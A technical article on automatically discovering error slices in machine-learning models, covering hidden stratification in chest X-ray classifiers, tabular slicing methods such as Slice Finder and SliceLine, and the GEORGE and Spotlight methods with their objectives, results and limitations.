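# Error slice discovery in machine-learning models: methods, objectives and their limits

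## What an error slice is and why average accuracy hides it

Error slice discovery is the automatic search for groups of similar inputs on which a trained machine-learning model does badly, in data where no label marks those groups in advance. A *slice* is a subset of the data whose members share some property: photographs of vintage cars, say, or X-rays of patients over 60. It is an *error slice* when the model does clearly worse on it than on the data as a whole. A *slice discovery method* is an algorithm that takes the trained model and labelled data and returns candidate error slices, which a person then inspects. (Radiologists also use "slice" for a two-dimensional section through a scan, an unrelated meaning.)

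Developers mostly compare models by their average accuracy over a whole test set. A model can do well on that measure and still fail on a very important group. The standard example comes from chest X-rays.

### The chest-drain case

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is commonly treated with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and shows up plainly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public set of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist on the team read through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set showed a drain.

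The team scored the network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the network reported a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without. The network did worse on patients without drains, who are the clinically important group because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, whereas patients with a drain are already being treated. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022) also stress this group's importance in *No Subclass Left Behind*.

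In their 2019 work, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues counted drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set, but that figure needs caution. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, used other annotations of the same dataset, made partly by non-experts, and found drains in 49.5% of the male and 42.8% of the female cases. They also found the effect of drains in both ChestX-ray14 and a second dataset, CheXpert. Their own network predicted a pneumothorax with consistently higher confidence when a drain was present, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

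Larger models still have this problem. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) compared several networks pretrained on medical images, using small pneumothoraces as a hard case. Most of the networks classified well when the image showed a chest tube, but without one, none did better than guessing when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on top of the frozen network. Retraining the networks improved the results significantly.

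Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave the name *hidden stratification* to the general phenomenon in which one class label covers several distinct kinds of case, nobody has recorded which cases belong to which kind, and the model performs better on some kinds than on others. They also found it in a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994, which caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. The gap was discovered after a radiologist had sorted the fractures into types by hand.

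### How an average hides a failure

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a model classifies 95% of the data with 98% accuracy and the remaining 5% with 40% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951,

or about 95%. If the model got every single example in the small group wrong, the figure would still be 93.1%. Yet in the first case the small group, a twentieth of the data, accounts for about 61% of all the errors (3.0 of every 4.9). The smaller the group, the less its failure moves the average. Training works on the same principle: the usual procedure minimises average error over the training examples, so a rare group has little influence on what the model learns.

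In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) tested five open models that take images and text on 6,048 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. The most accurate, MedGemma-4B, answered 70% correctly. It found 95% of the cases of atelectasis (a partly airless lung) but wrongly reported the condition in 68% of the X-rays that did not show it, and it found only 38% of the pneumothoraces. Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, found none of the 432 pneumothoraces, although HuatuoGPT found 64% of the cases of infiltration. Their overall accuracy was 53% and 52% respectively, on a set where guessing gives 50%, so the averages already showed poor performance, but not that the failure was total for one diagnosis and partial for another.

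Kale and Bajwa could split their scores by diagnosis because the dataset has a label for each diagnosis. It has no label for chest drains, and a failure linked to an unlabelled feature like this goes unnoticed until someone thinks to look for it.

### The problem stated formally

Let *f* be a fixed, trained model. Its *loss* on an input *x* with correct label *y*, written ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*), measures how wrong the model is on that example. The simplest is the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Classifiers more often use log loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so a confident mistake has a much higher loss than a hesitant one. The average loss over a group of examples is the group's *risk*. With the 0/1 loss, risk is the error rate.

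A *slicing function* *g* is a learned rule that takes an example and its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. Some methods instead return a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The rule uses the label because the same feature can produce opposite errors. In the chest-drain case, the model tends to raise false alarms on healthy lungs with a drain and to miss collapsed lungs without one, so these are two different slices.

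Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the task as follows. Given the model and a labelled validation set, find slicing functions such that

risk of the examples with *g* = 1 > risk of the whole population + ε,

with each slice as coherent as possible. The margin ε sets how much worse than average a group has to be before it counts, and its value depends on the application.

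*Coherence* is the degree to which the members of a slice share one property that a person could name. Without this requirement, the task would be trivial and useless, because a slicing function could select exactly the examples the model gets wrong. That group has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing else in common. Coherence is harder to check than a high error rate because it depends on what a person would recognise. The methods differ largely in what they use as a proxy for it.

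*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reverses the inequality because it uses a performance score such as accuracy, where higher is better. An error slice is then one that scores more than ε below the comparison group, with ε set to 10 percentage points of accuracy in the paper's experiments. *Domino* also compares the slice with the examples outside it, whereas Yu and colleagues compare it with the whole population. If a slice makes up a share *q* of the data, its gap to the whole is (1 − *q*) times its gap to the rest. For the 5% group above, the gaps are 55 and 58 points, so the choice hardly matters. For a slice that covers half the data, the gap to the whole is only half the gap to the rest, so the same ε can make it an error slice under one definition but not the other.

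Both definitions call for data that the model did not train on. Deep networks fit their training data closely, sometimes almost perfectly, and Yu and colleagues point out that the few remaining errors are a poor guide to how the model will behave on new inputs. A model with no training errors has no error slices in its training set, even if it does badly on some group in new data.

### Why a list of the worst errors is not enough

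A simpler procedure is to sort the validation examples by loss and read those with the highest loss. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examines such lists for several models. For a language model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, almost all of the highest-loss reviews were mislabelled. A typical one called a CD a waste of money and said one star was too high, but the reviewer had given it four or five stars. The review was therefore labelled positive, and the model's correct prediction of negative had a high loss.

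Sorting examples by log loss is likely to put labelling errors above real error slices. Suppose a good model for a two-class task gives the right answer a probability of 99%, but the recorded label is the other class. The loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. An example from a real error slice, where the model is unsure and gives the correct answer 30%, has a loss of only about 1.2. A few dozen labelling errors are enough to push a whole slice off the first page of the sorted list.

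Apart from the problem of mislabelling, a ranking of single examples by loss doesn't show which errors belong together. For a network that guessed gender from photographs of faces, the highest-loss images were a mix of covered faces, poor lighting, blur and faces partly out of the frame. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, many of the highest-loss images had odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel in a tree with a slice of pizza. Each of these errors has some explanation, but grouping them requires a measure of which examples are alike.

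### Searching data that has columns

In a table, likeness comes ready-made. Each row has an age, a sex, an occupation, and a slice is a condition on the columns, such as "age over 60 and female". Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built a system called Slice Finder that searches through such conditions. Their running example is a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. A selection of its slices:

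| Slice | People | Average log loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | – |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | −0.29 |
| Professional specialty | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The effect size is the difference between the average loss inside the slice and the average loss outside it, divided by a pooled standard deviation of the individual losses. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so none of these gaps is dramatic. Slice Finder keeps a slice only if its effect size passes a user-set threshold and the difference is statistically significant. It ranks slices with fewer conditions first and, among those with the same number of conditions, puts larger slices first.

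A search over thousands of conditions will find some groups that look bad only by luck. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is already 34%. Slice Finder therefore makes its test stricter as the search goes on.

The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of columns and values, and Slice Finder does not examine them all. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, showed how to find the top slices exactly. They give each slice the score

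α × (slice error ÷ overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (size of dataset ÷ size of slice − 1),

which rewards a high error rate and penalises a small group; α sets the balance. It has to exceed one half, because a slice cannot contain more than all of the errors, and at α = 0.5 the penalty cancels any possible reward. With α = 0.95, the 5% group from the earlier arithmetic would score about 9.7, against 0 for the whole dataset. The search is feasible because each added condition can only shrink a slice and its total error. Once a slice is too small, or cannot reach a competitive score, the algorithm skips every narrower slice inside it.

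Sagadeeva and Boehm dropped Slice Finder's correction for chance, reasoning that a minimum slice size and a human reader make false discoveries unlikely. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) give some reason to doubt this in *Measurement Under Selection*. SliceLine returned high-error groups in a language model's answers to two public benchmarks, but none of the properties they tested passed a comparison with shuffled data and a check on fresh examples. However, with 150 and 115 questions, their procedure would have missed all but very large differences. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) address the trade-off between size and severity in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*. Their method lets the user set a minimum group size, then searches for the group whose outcomes deviate most from the norm. They tested it on ordinary target variables, not on model errors.

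A slice defined by a condition on the dataset's columns is coherent whatever the search procedure, because the condition also describes the slice. However, this approach can only find slices that the available columns can express.

### Images and text

Unlike a table, a set of images or texts has no column for an attribute such as "chest drain", so some methods create the columns. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, 2025) describes a family of "tag-then-slice" methods, which generate descriptive attributes for each image and then search combinations of them as one would in a table. The search can only return combinations of attributes that the tagging step produced.

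The other remedy, which most methods in this field use, is to group inputs by their *embeddings* instead of by named attributes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. Each layer of a neural network produces one as it processes the input. A group of inputs with neighbouring embeddings and a high average loss is a candidate error slice, and a person then has to work out what those inputs share.

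Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic version in 2019. They took the network's internal features for the pneumothorax cases and ran k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. Without drain labels, the algorithm had roughly recovered the division that a radiologist had found by reviewing the mistakes. On a set of bone X-rays, the same procedure failed to separate out images with metal implants, a group the model handled unusually well. These images made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

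The approach depends on the embedding separating inputs that the model treats differently. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this separation may fail. Training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to its task, such as differences in how a machine took the image, but the members of an error slice may share one of those ignored properties.

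## GEORGE: clustering a classifier's features to find hidden subclasses

In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered a network's features and found that the clusters identified chest drains but missed metal implants. GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2020, develops the same idea into a complete procedure. It first discovers slices by clustering a trained classifier's features to estimate unlabeled subclasses. It then tries to correct the weaknesses it has found by training a new classifier to do as well as possible on the subclass where it performs worst.

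Waterbirds, one of the datasets the paper tests on, illustrates the problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds cut from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so a classifier could label 95% of the images correctly from the background alone. The link between background and label is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data but not in general. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Another dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Only 1,387 of the blond faces, or 6%, are men's.

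Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation, can fail on rare groups. Hazy Research (2020), the Stanford group behind GEORGE, illustrates this with a plot of two classes, each with a common and a rare subclass. The boundary with the lowest average loss separates the two common subclasses but leaves the rare ones on the wrong side. Sohoni and colleagues prove, for a linear classifier in an example of this type, that accuracy on the rare subclasses approaches zero as they shrink towards nothing, even though another boundary would classify almost everything correctly. GEORGE therefore aims to raise *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subclass where the model does worst.

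### From features to clusters

GEORGE first trains a neural network in the ordinary way on the recorded class labels. It then takes the output of the penultimate layer, the list of numbers that the last layer converts into class scores, as each example's embedding. Next, it applies UMAP, an algorithm that makes the embeddings much shorter while trying to keep each point near its original neighbours. Sohoni and colleagues found that this reduction improved the clusters.

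GEORGE clusters each class separately, so waterbirds never share a cluster with landbirds. A water background helps the classifier recognize waterbirds but leads it to misclassify landbirds, so a cluster that mixed the two classes could hide both effects.

To decide how many clusters a class should have, GEORGE uses the silhouette score. For one example, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Its silhouette is

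(*b* − *a*) ÷ max(*a*, *b*),

which is close to 1 for an example deep inside its cluster, about 0 for one on the border and negative for one that lies nearer to another cluster. GEORGE compares different numbers of clusters by a criterion based on this score, which requires no subclass labels.

Plots showed that two standard algorithms, k-means and Gaussian mixture models (which describe the data as a sum of bell-shaped clouds), often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This is a serious fault because the rare subclass on which a model fails is often a small cluster. GEORGE therefore over-clusters. It runs the algorithm again with more clusters, looks for small groups that the first run missed, and filters out those that seem spurious.

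GEORGE clusters the data by similarity, without looking for errors, and then computes the accuracy on each cluster. A cluster may therefore be an error slice or a group that the model handles well.

However, loss can still influence the clusters, because Sohoni and colleagues also use an alternative to the UMAP features. This is the "loss component", which measures how far an example's embedding lies from the classifier's decision boundary and on which side. They reason that subclasses with very different losses should be easier to separate this way. In a two-class network with a linear last layer, the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−*m*)), where *m* is this distance, scaled by the size of the last layer's weights and counted as positive on the correct side. Sorting one class by its loss component is therefore the same as sorting it by loss. The algorithm still looks for natural groupings rather than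 the highest loss, but with this representation it groups examples by their loss.

### Does a gap in accuracy guarantee a cluster?

Sohoni and colleagues argue that hidden subclasses should show up in a network's features. The network's prediction depends only on its penultimate-layer features, so if two subclasses of the same class had identical feature distributions, the network would be equally accurate on both. If it is more accurate on one, their feature distributions must differ, and a larger gap in accuracy requires a larger difference.

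A short calculation shows how much this guarantees. Suppose a model is right on 95% of one subclass and 60% of another of equal size. Anyone who knew the labels could guess that an example belongs to the better subclass if the model is right and to the worse one if it is wrong. This guess would be correct in (95 + 40) ÷ 2 = 67.5% of cases, against 50% for a coin toss, so the subclasses are separable to some degree. But if the worse subclass made up only 5% of the class, as in Waterbirds, the model's errors in every 1,000 examples would include 20 of the 50 rare ones and about 48 common ones.

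Clustering also requires data that fall into groups, and a large accuracy gap between subclasses does not ensure that. For example, two equally large subclasses might have loss components that follow bell curves of the same width, with centres two standard deviations apart. If the decision boundary runs midway between the centres, the model gets 84% of one subclass right and 16% of the other, even though the combined distribution has only one peak. An algorithm set to find two clusters would split this distribution in half, but it would do the same to a class with no subclasses.

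Overfitting weakens the argument further, because GEORGE fits its clusters to the training set. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds until they classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but worst-group accuracy on test images was 60.0%. Such a network has an accuracy gap only on new data, so the gap is not evidence of how the training features are arranged.

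### Retraining for the worst cluster

For retraining, GEORGE uses *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimises the risk of the worst group:

min over models *f* of [max over groups *g* of (average loss of *f* on *g*)].

Sagawa and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for this. It keeps a weight for every group. When it draws a training example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Groups with high loss gain weight, so later adjustments concentrate on them. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

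The group DRO objective alone is not enough, because once a network fits every training example, the worst group's training loss is also close to zero and group DRO has little to improve. On CelebA with standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% from both ordinary training and group DRO. When they applied a much stronger penalty on large weights, which stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training fell to 37.8%. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with 88.3% for group DRO and 25.0% for ordinary training.

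The original group DRO needs a group label for every training example. GEORGE uses its clusters as the labels. It also assigns the validation examples to clusters and keeps the *checkpoint* (a saved version of the network) with the best accuracy on its worst cluster.

Some evidence suggested that approximate groups would be good enough. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of the person's sex and added four irrelevant attributes, such as "smiling", which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, not far below the 86.7% they got with exact groups. However, lipstick is a close stand-in for sex, and people had labelled it by hand. Sohoni and colleagues expected little harm even if GEORGE's clusters were no better than random groupings, because every random group would have about the same loss as its class.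 In their experiments, random groups gave results generally comparable to those of ordinary training.

### A guarantee for Gaussian subclasses

The paper's Theorem 1 sets out conditions under which estimated subclasses are as good as known ones. The proof does not need to assign each example to the right subclass. Suppose that one knew how the features *x* are distributed in each subclass *c* and in the class as a whole. One could then give every example in the class the weight

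p(*x* | subclass *c*) ÷ p(*x* | class of *c*),

which is high for examples typical of the subclass. The weighted average loss over the class is an unbiased estimate of the subclass's risk, so a model can train against the worst subclass without any subclass labels.

In practice these distributions have to be estimated from data. The theorem assumes that each subclass follows its own distinct Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. It also assumes that the model's parameters are bounded and that neither the model nor the loss changes abruptly. If one estimates the distributions with a particular published algorithm for Gaussian mixtures, then with high probability

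worst-subclass risk of the trained model − lowest achievable worst-subclass risk ≤ Õ(√(1/*n*)),

where *n* is the number of training examples and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, four times as much data halves the bound. Training with the true subclass labels has the same rate.

For the theorem to apply to images, one must also know the feature space in which the subclasses are Gaussian and be able to recover each image's position in it. A trained network's penultimate layer may or may not provide that. The main experiments also depart from the theorem by assigning each image to a single cluster instead of giving it a probability of belonging to each cluster. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that estimating a distribution this accurately is a strong requirement and "difficult to ensure in practice". One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked how relevant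 the theory was in practice, and found the clustering step "somewhat intricate", with no clear indication of how much the results depended on its details.

### Accuracy after retraining

Sohoni and colleagues compared GEORGE with ordinary training and with group DRO using the true subclass labels. These are the figures from the revised paper of 2022, in per cent, with overall accuracy in brackets:

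| Dataset | Ordinary training | GEORGE | Group DRO with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3 (97.3) | 76.2 (95.7) | 90.7 (92.7) |
| CelebA | 40.3 (95.7) | 53.7 (94.6) | 89.3 (92.8) |
| U-MNIST | 93.9 (98.7) | 95.7 (98.1) | 96.8 (98.0) |

U-MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with 95% of the eights removed; the task is to tell digits below five from the rest. GEORGE improved worst-group accuracy on all three datasets but lowered overall accuracy by between half a point and two points. It closed nearly half of the gap to training with true labels on Waterbirds, but only about a quarter on CelebA.

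The CelebA result improved greatly when GEORGE clustered features from BiT, a network pretrained on a very large general collection of images. Retraining as before then raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, close to the result with true labels, while overall accuracy fell to 91.5%. On the other datasets, BiT features did worse than those of the network trained on the task. Without subclass labels, a developer would have no direct way to tell which embedding to use.

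The revised paper reports a largest gain over ordinary training of 22 points, up from 14 in the 2020 version. No gain in the table exceeds 13.4 points. The 22-point gain comes from a separate Waterbirds experiment that used a different mix of validation images to choose the checkpoint.

Sagawa and colleagues had placed half of each class's validation and test birds on each background so that there would be enough rare images for a reliable measurement. Sohoni and colleagues normally reweight these images to restore the 95-to-5 split of the training set. When they left out the reweighting on the validation set, the rare images counted for much more in each cluster's accuracy, and GEORGE chose a better checkpoint, with a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% instead of 76.2%. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training, with its checkpoint chosen by average accuracy on the same images, fell from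 63.3% to 60.7%. The headline figure of 22.6 points is the difference between 83.3% and 60.7%. Of these points, 12.9 are the gain with the usual reweighting, 7.1 come from GEORGE's better checkpoint and 2.6 come from the weaker baseline.

Sohoni and colleagues defend the experiment by arguing that training and validation data often differ in real applications. But a developer who set aside a random part of the training data for validation would get the same 95-to-5 split. The developer would have to suspect already that waterbirds on land are an error slice before collecting extra photographs of them.

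### How well the clusters match the subclasses

For each subclass on which the model did badly, the authors looked for the cluster that matched it best. *Precision* is the share of the cluster's members that belong to the subclass, and *recall* is the share of the subclass that the cluster contains. For blond men in CelebA, precision was 0.14 and recall 0.88. A cluster with those values would contain about 1,220 of the 1,387 blond men, along with some 7,500 blond women. Men would be more than twice as common in it as among all blond faces, but a person looking through a sample would see mostly women and might not think of sex as the common property.

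The Waterbirds clusters were similar, with recall above 0.9 but a precision of 0.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.33 for landbirds on water. A cluster that simply gathered the images the model finds hard would show the same pattern of high recall and low precision. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how far errors alone can point to a rare subclass. If a share ρ of the examples follow the spurious correlation, and the model's prediction agrees with the spurious feature except in a share ε of cases, then the share of rare examples among its errors is

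(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) ÷ [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. GEORGE's clusters fell far short of that. The network's 63.3% accuracy on the worst group shows that it had learned something about the birds themselves, whereas the formula assumes that it follows only the background. The clusters may also have included many images that the network classified correctly.

With BiT features, the best cluster for blond men had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.68, and Sohoni and colleagues partly attribute the better retrained model to this. Results in the 2020 version complicate that explanation. Its BiT cluster had a precision of only 0.15 and a recall of 0.98, yet retraining brought worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. The task-trained features in that version gave a precision of 0.13, a recall of 0.90 and a worst-group accuracy of 52.4%. Retrained accuracy is therefore a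 poor guide to how coherent the clusters were.

GEORGE can also serve purely as a measuring tool, with the accuracy on the worst cluster standing in for the unknown worst-group accuracy. The revised figures, in per cent, show how well this works:

| Dataset and model | Overall | Worst cluster | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 97.3 | 76.8 | 63.3 |
| Waterbirds, GEORGE | 95.7 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
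| CelebA, ordinary training | 95.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| CelebA, GEORGE | 94.6 | 70.8 | 53.7 |

In every row, accuracy on the worst cluster is a better guide to worst-group accuracy than overall accuracy is, but it is still too high, by 13.5 points for ordinary training on Waterbirds. This is because the clusters have low precision, and the many common examples in them raise their accuracy. The estimate can also be too low. With BiT clusters, it was 33.9% for ordinary training on CelebA, while the true worst-group accuracy was 40.3%.

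Sohoni and colleagues suggest estimating the benefit of retraining by comparing worst-cluster accuracy before and after. The estimate is close on CelebA (14.1 points against a true gain of 13.4) but far too low on Waterbirds (1.5 points against 12.9).

### Coloured patches and biopsied lesions

The most useful discovery came from ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs that a classifier must label benign or malignant. About half of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion, which makes them very easy to classify. The class labels do not record the patches. GEORGE split the images without a patch into more than one cluster, but once the authors merged those clusters, the clustering separated images with and without a patch almost perfectly.

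That split also reflected whether lesions had needed histopathology, the examination of a tissue sample under a microscope. In 70% of the runs, at least 77% of the images in one cluster without patches showed such lesions, compared with less than 7% in each of the other clusters. The network had an AUC of 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign images were limited to those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were limited to lesions that had needed histopathology. So the model was weakest on the cases that doctors had also found difficult, and the easy images with patches raised its overall score.

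Retraining did not help on the histopathology cases, where GEORGE's AUC was 0.876 and even group DRO with the true subclass labels got 0.875. The paper distinguishes subclasses that are inherently hard from those that are merely rare, and group DRO can be expected to help only with the rare ones. The clusters were still useful for measuring performance on the difficult lesions, where a developer who chose the classifier's decision threshold from its overall score would get worse results than intended.

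### Later comparisons

GEORGE's results depend heavily on the number of clusters when that number is set by hand. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, a 2026 paper, ran GEORGE with plain k-means and with Gaussian mixtures, using two, four, six or eight clusters per class. In one set of tests with k-means, GEORGE's average worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with two clusters and 58.6% with eight. The paper's own method did better at every setting. These runs show why GEORGE needs to choose the number of clusters automatically, but they did not use that feature and so don't test how well it works.

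Later methods have reached much higher worst-group accuracy than GEORGE on the image benchmarks. Garg and colleagues list 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA for "just train twice", which gives extra weight to the examples that a first, briefly trained model got wrong. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data, reached 92.1% and 86.9%. Unlike GEORGE, both methods use group labels on the validation set.

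Those labels make a large difference even to ordinary training. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), an ordinary network reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.6% on CelebA when the researchers used group labels only to tune its settings and decide when to stop training. GEORGE reached 53.7% with its own features and no group labels.

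## Spotlight: searching for one region of high average loss

d'Eon and colleagues released Spotlight in 2021 and revised it for publication in 2022. It searches a trained network's embeddings directly for a region where the average loss is high. GEORGE, by contrast, first divides all of the data into clusters and then computes how well the model does on each one.

### The objective

Take *N* labelled examples that the model did not train on. For example *i*, let *x*ᵢ be its embedding from the network's last hidden layer and ℓᵢ its loss. A spotlight is a ball in the embedding space, with a centre μ and a precision τ. It gives each example the weight

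*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0),

where ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖ is the distance from the example to the centre. An example exactly at the centre has a weight of 1. Halfway to the edge the weight is 0.75, and it reaches 0 at a distance of 1/√τ, the ball's radius, so a larger τ means a smaller ball. This is the 2022 formula. The 2021 version used a bell curve, which falls towards zero without reaching it.

Spotlight looks for the μ and τ with the highest weighted average loss:

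max over μ, τ of (Σ *k*ᵢℓᵢ ÷ Σ *k*ᵢ), subject to Σ *k*ᵢ ≥ *S*.

The number *S* is the smallest total weight a spotlight may have. With 50,000 images and *S* set to 2% of the data, the total must be at least 1,000, which could come from 1,000 images at full weight or 2,000 at half weight.

Without *S*, the region would shrink onto the single example with the highest loss, because a weighted average cannot exceed that loss and a ball containing only that example attains it. This solution is useless, and in the Amazon reviews the example would probably be a labelling error. On photographs of faces, d'Eon and colleagues found that average loss rose as the spotlight shrank, from 0.56 when it covered 10% of the data to 0.70 at 2%, 0.91 at 0.5% and 1.51 at 0.1%.

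Nothing in this objective measures coherence. Like GEORGE, Spotlight relies on the assumption that inputs with nearby embeddings tend to be alike.

### How the search runs

The search starts with μ at the origin and τ at 0.0001, which gives a ball of radius 100, wide enough to contain the whole dataset. Adam, a standard optimisation algorithm, then adjusts μ and τ over 5,000 steps, and the step size halves whenever progress stalls.

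The limit on size makes this harder, because the best regions tend to lie close to it. When d'Eon and colleagues penalised only regions that had already fallen below *S*, the search often got stuck on poor solutions. They therefore added a margin *w* above the limit and subtracted a penalty from the objective:

*C* × (Σ *k*ᵢ − (*S* + *w*))² ÷ *w*² if Σ *k*ᵢ < *S* + *w*, and 0 otherwise.

The constant *C* is 1 for a task with two classes and 10 for one with thousands, which is large compared with typical losses. The margin starts at *N* − *S*, so at first every region smaller than the whole dataset is penalized. It then shrinks steadily to 5% of *S*. The ball can contract only as the margin shrinks, which gives the search time to settle on a broad area of high loss before it narrows.

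The 2022 paper prints the penalty differently, as the maximum of the squared term and zero. A square is never negative, so the maximum has no effect, and the printed formula would also penalise regions larger than *S* + *w*. With *S* at 1,000 and *w* at 50, a region with a total weight of 2,000 would be penalised by 361 × *C*. This is a misprint, since the paper's text describes a penalty on regions with fewer than *S* + *w* points. The copy of the original code in the software package Domino also applies the penalty only below that threshold.

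To find further error slices, the method discounts the losses that the first spotlight has covered,

ℓᵢ′ = (1 − *k*ᵢ ÷ largest *k*) × ℓᵢ,

and runs the search again. The example with the largest weight now has a loss of zero, while examples outside the ball keep their full loss. Those just inside the edge keep most of theirs, so the next ball may overlap with the first.

Spotlight's success can depend on the optimiser's settings. It did worse in the *Domino* paper's comparison than its authors expected, and they suspect that the learning rate was too low. This is plausible given the Domino package's defaults, which allow 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. Adam seldom moves a parameter by more than the learning rate in one step, so the logarithm of τ, which the code adjusts, could rise by only about 1. That would shrink the region's width from 100 to about 61, whereas 5,000 steps at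 the same learning rate could shrink it to about 8. If the experiments used those defaults, the search may have stopped while the region was still far too wide.

### Comparison with GEORGE's approach

Spotlight models only one region of the space. Each step measures the distance from every example to a single centre, so doubling the data doubles the computation, whereas the computation for GEORGE's clustering grows faster than the dataset. Finding each spotlight in the paper took under a minute on one GPU.

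A ball can also contain examples from several classes, while each GEORGE cluster contains only one. Mixing classes helps when a model confuses a family of classes with one another. But in any cluster that mixes classes, correct predictions on one class can hide failures on another.

### What the spotlights contained

D'Eon and colleagues judged by eye what the examples with the highest weights had in common. For text, where reading the examples revealed little, they listed the words that were unusually frequent in each spotlight.

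FairFace is a collection of 100,000 photographs of faces with labels for perceived age, race and gender. The researchers trained a small image network, ResNet-18, to predict gender. The first spotlight contained faces in profile, the second mostly young children, the third many shadowed or partly hidden faces, the fourth Black faces in poor light and the fifth Asian faces. Spotlight did not use the age and race labels, but the researchers could check its results against them, and they concluded that the network did badly on Black people and on the very young and very old. GEORGE produced six clusters. In each of the three with the highest loss, the faces all had the same gender label but little else in common, although several people in one cluster wore glasses.

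On ImageNet, the spotlights for a publicly available ResNet-18 contained groups of confusable classes: people in cluttered workplaces, tools, animals hidden in foliage, food and people posing, and dogs outdoors. Many of these pictures show several things that could each be the correct label, so the high loss comes partly from the labelling scheme. D'Eon and colleagues therefore suggest allowing several labels per image. GEORGE's clustering failed on this dataset when subdividing classes of only 50 images.

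The clearest discovery came from 20,000 Amazon reviews, where the first spotlight picked out reviews in Spanish. The model consistently classified these as negative because it had been trained only on English sentences. The second spotlight contained long-winded reviews of novels, and the third contained reviews that mentioned returns and other customer service. A positive review that described a returned product had a very high loss.

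GEORGE also found much of this. One of its clusters resembled the spotlight of novel reviews, and another contained only positive reviews, many of them in Spanish. The second cluster arguably describes the Spanish failure more exactly, because a model that labels every Spanish review negative is wrong only about the positive ones.

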